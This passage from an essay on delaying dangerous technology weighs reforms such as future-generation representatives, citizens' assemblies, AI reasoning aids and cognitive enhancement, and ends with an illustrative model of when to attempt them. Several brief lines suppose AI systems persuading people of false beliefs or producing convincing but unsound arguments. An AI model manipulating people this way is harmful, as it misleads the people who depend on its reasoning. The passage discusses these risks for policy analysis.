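A treaty that delays one technology meets Assadi's conditions only for that technology. States would still compete in everything else, and their values could change during the delay. Assadi notes that advanced AI might let people preserve their values, because AI systems don't have to age or die and people could reset them if their goals drifted. But using AI this way could cause lock-in, and it would require the launch that people were delaying.

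Ord and Assadi both expect values to change during a long wait. Ord expects argument and experience to drive much of the change, while Assadi fears that success in competition will. A delay is more likely to improve judgement if groups don't lose wealth or territory by changing their minds.

### Four proposed reforms

If waiting alone is too slow or too risky, people could try to improve the decision directly. Four proposals for doing this address different mistakes and would need agreement from different people.

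| Reform | Error it should reduce | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Representatives for future generations | False launches that benefit voters and harm people born later | Parliaments, which would accept a check on their own power |
| Assemblies of randomly chosen citizens | False launches and false refusals that result from lobbying or deadlock | Governments, which would have to follow unwelcome advice |
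| AI systems that help people reason | Misread evidence and poor forecasts | Officials, and the companies that build the systems |
| Human cognitive enhancement | Mistakes about problems too hard for present researchers | Patients or parents, regulators, and every state needed to keep the delay going |

Some experimental evidence supports appointing representatives for future people. In a laboratory game that Kamijo and colleagues ran in 2017, groups could take more money for themselves or leave more for the groups that played after them. When one member of the group spoke for later players, 60 percent of participants chose the more sustainable option, compared with 28 percent otherwise. The sums were small and the harm was obvious, so the game is weak evidence about whether such a representative would recognise a dangerous technology.

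Real offices of this kind have had little power or have not lasted long. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, who can advise public bodies but not overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had criticised, but he also gave its cost as a reason. Israel's parliament created a similar post in 2001, left it empty after the first commissioner's term ended in 2006 and later abolished it. Hungary merged its commissioner's office into a general ombudsman's in 2012.

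Citizens' assemblies have a better record of reaching decisions. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended a much more liberal abortion law, and about two thirds of voters supported the change in a referendum the next year. In British Columbia, 160 citizens designed a new voting system in 2004. Nearly 58 percent of voters supported it, but the government had required 60 percent. Like the residents' panel in Cambridge that examined recombinant DNA, these assemblies mastered a complicated subject. But nobody can check whether they were right, because the questions were largely about values. An assembly also depends on whoever chooses its question and its experts.

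MacAskill suggests letting AI systems supply arguments while people keep the final judgement, perhaps handing over more of it gradually. He thinks it would be reckless simply to tell an AI to find out what is right and do it. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes giving citizens very capable AI advisers, partly so that citizens can stop others from taking their power.

The direct evidence on AI assistance mostly concerns factual questions. Schoenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that people's forecasts were roughly a quarter more accurate with a strong language model than with a much weaker one. However, a version instructed to be overconfident also helped, so good advice can't have been the only cause. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in the same year that talking to an AI system reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and the effect lasted for at least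 two months. That experiment used AI to correct false beliefs, but someone could use the same persuasive skill to spread them.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people could use the halt they propose to become more intelligent. Smarter researchers might then solve the safety problems that today's researchers cannot. Schooling already raises IQ scores by an estimated one to five points per extra year. A 2019 study calculated that using the genetic data then available to select embryos would add only about 2.5 points on average. A child born this way would also need some 25 years to become a researcher. Nobody has yet demonstrated large gains in intelligence in healthy adults.

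Intelligence also helps with only some kinds of error. A cleverer official would probably misread fewer studies but would be just as likely to want a promotion or a profit. Aristotle was wrong about slavery, but not for lack of intelligence, and Dai's examples of overconfidence include some very clever people. Genetic enhancement may also be irreversible, and Ord lists it among the steps that should wait for the reflection.

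### Whether AI should become good at philosophy first

Dai argues that developers should pause soon and use the time to make AI competent at philosophy and long-term strategy. AI learns best from large amounts of data or from feedback that is quick and easy to get. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but there is no similar way to mark an essay on ethics. So AI may speed up mathematics, science and the manipulation of people much more than it speeds up philosophy. It could even slow philosophy down by producing convincing but bad arguments, or by encouraging people's own bad ideas. Dai thinks that if developers solved this problem during a first pause, later pauses would be easier to arrange and more productive.

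The opposing view is that AI could do much of the work, so a pause would be far more useful, perhaps ten times as useful, once AI is good enough to help. Philosophy doesn't have to wait for laboratory results because it needs only thinking, which AI can supply in abundance. On this view, a pause just after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing. Dai accepts that AI could speed up philosophy more than science because philosophy doesn't need experiments, but only if the AI is good at philosophy.

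The benefit of more time or reformed institutions depends largely on whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose one new argument in ten is sound, and reviewers accept 90 percent of sound arguments and 10 percent of unsound ones. Half of the arguments they accept are then unsound. An AI that produces ten times as many arguments of the same quality leaves that share unchanged. If it also makes unsound arguments more persuasive, so that reviewers accept 30 percent of them, the share rises to three quarters.

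MacAskill's plan to leave judgement with people protects them from an AI with bad values, but it doesn't help much if people judge poorly. Letting an AI judge instead would avoid that problem only if someone could establish that it judged better. Developers could test it on old disputes that people have since settled, but its training data will usually include how those disputes were settled.

Stocker considers the extreme case in which a computer carries out the reflection. He cites estimates that all the thoughts humans have ever had amount to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. The reflection might then take days instead of millennia, leaving rivals little time to break the agreement. But people would have to build the computer first, and could make an irreversible mistake while doing so.

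These arguments suggest different tasks for different stages. Research on how to recognise good philosophical work doesn't require the most advanced AI, so people can begin it before a pause or early in one. Using AI to do philosophy on a large scale makes sense only after that research has succeeded. Waiting for more capable AI is a gamble that it will be better at finding the truth than at persuading people.

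### The starting problem

Existing institutions would have to choose a better replacement, build it and then obey it, and each step takes some of the judgement or restraint they lack. A government that can't tell good advice from bad may pick the wrong reform. Officials may build a weak version of the right one. Parliaments may abolish the new institution as soon as it gets in their way, as Israel's did.

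Reform is still possible, since better institutions have come out of worse ones before. In 1997, a British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days of taking office. It gave up a useful power, but it gained the trust of investors and no longer had to take the blame for every rise in rates. Reform is easier when those who lose power receive something in return. It is also easier when the improvement is small enough for the existing institution to recognise. The slightly better institution can then choose the next step. But people may never take the first step if all its benefits go to future generations.

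How much a failed reform loses depends on when people attempt it. Suppose a reform would raise an institution's chance of using evidence correctly from 0.5 to 0.9, and that choosing, building and obeying it each have a 70 percent chance of success. The reform then succeeds about 34 percent of the time. In the table, when the institution fails to use evidence correctly, it refuses everything if the chance of harm is 20 percent and launches everything if the chance is 50 percent. A short delay for reform loses 2. If people attempt reform before any delay, there is an even chance that someone launches the technology before the reform is finished.

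| Plan | Value with a 20% chance of harm | Value with a 50% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 40 (launch) | 0 (refuse) |
| Full delay without reform | 30 | −10 |
| Reform before any delay | 44 | −20 |
| Reform during a full delay | 41 | 4 |
| Short delay for reform, then a full delay only if it succeeds | 46 | 8 |

The short delay does best because, if reform fails, people launch a technology that looks good or refuse one that looks bad, rather than wait a long time under the old institution. If nobody can end the delay after a failed reform, the value with a 20 percent chance of harm falls from 46 to 39, which is worse than launching at once.

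Reforming institutions before any delay is the best plan when the technology is still years away. With a 20 percent chance of harm, it beats the short delay if the chance of an early launch is below about 25 percent. With a 50 percent chance of harm, the chance of an early launch must be below about 3 percent, because such a launch is then much worse. Governments that expect a dangerous technology should therefore begin reforms before it is ready and have a way to stop a launch if the reforms aren't finished in time.

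Reforming an institution during a full delay lets it practise on real decisions. But its leaders will be busy with the technology, and agreement will be harder to reach, as with voting rules, because companies and officials will know by then which reforms would help or hurt them.

A delay meant only for reform also needs a goal that someone can achieve in the time available. A few months may be enough to appoint an assembly, give an outside body access to the evidence and pass a law that obliges ministers to respond to its advice, but not to correct the flaws on Dai's list or raise a generation of more intelligent researchers. Before the delay starts, its organisers should write down what the reformed institution must be able to do by the end, and give someone outside the institution the power to end the delay if it can't meet those requirements.
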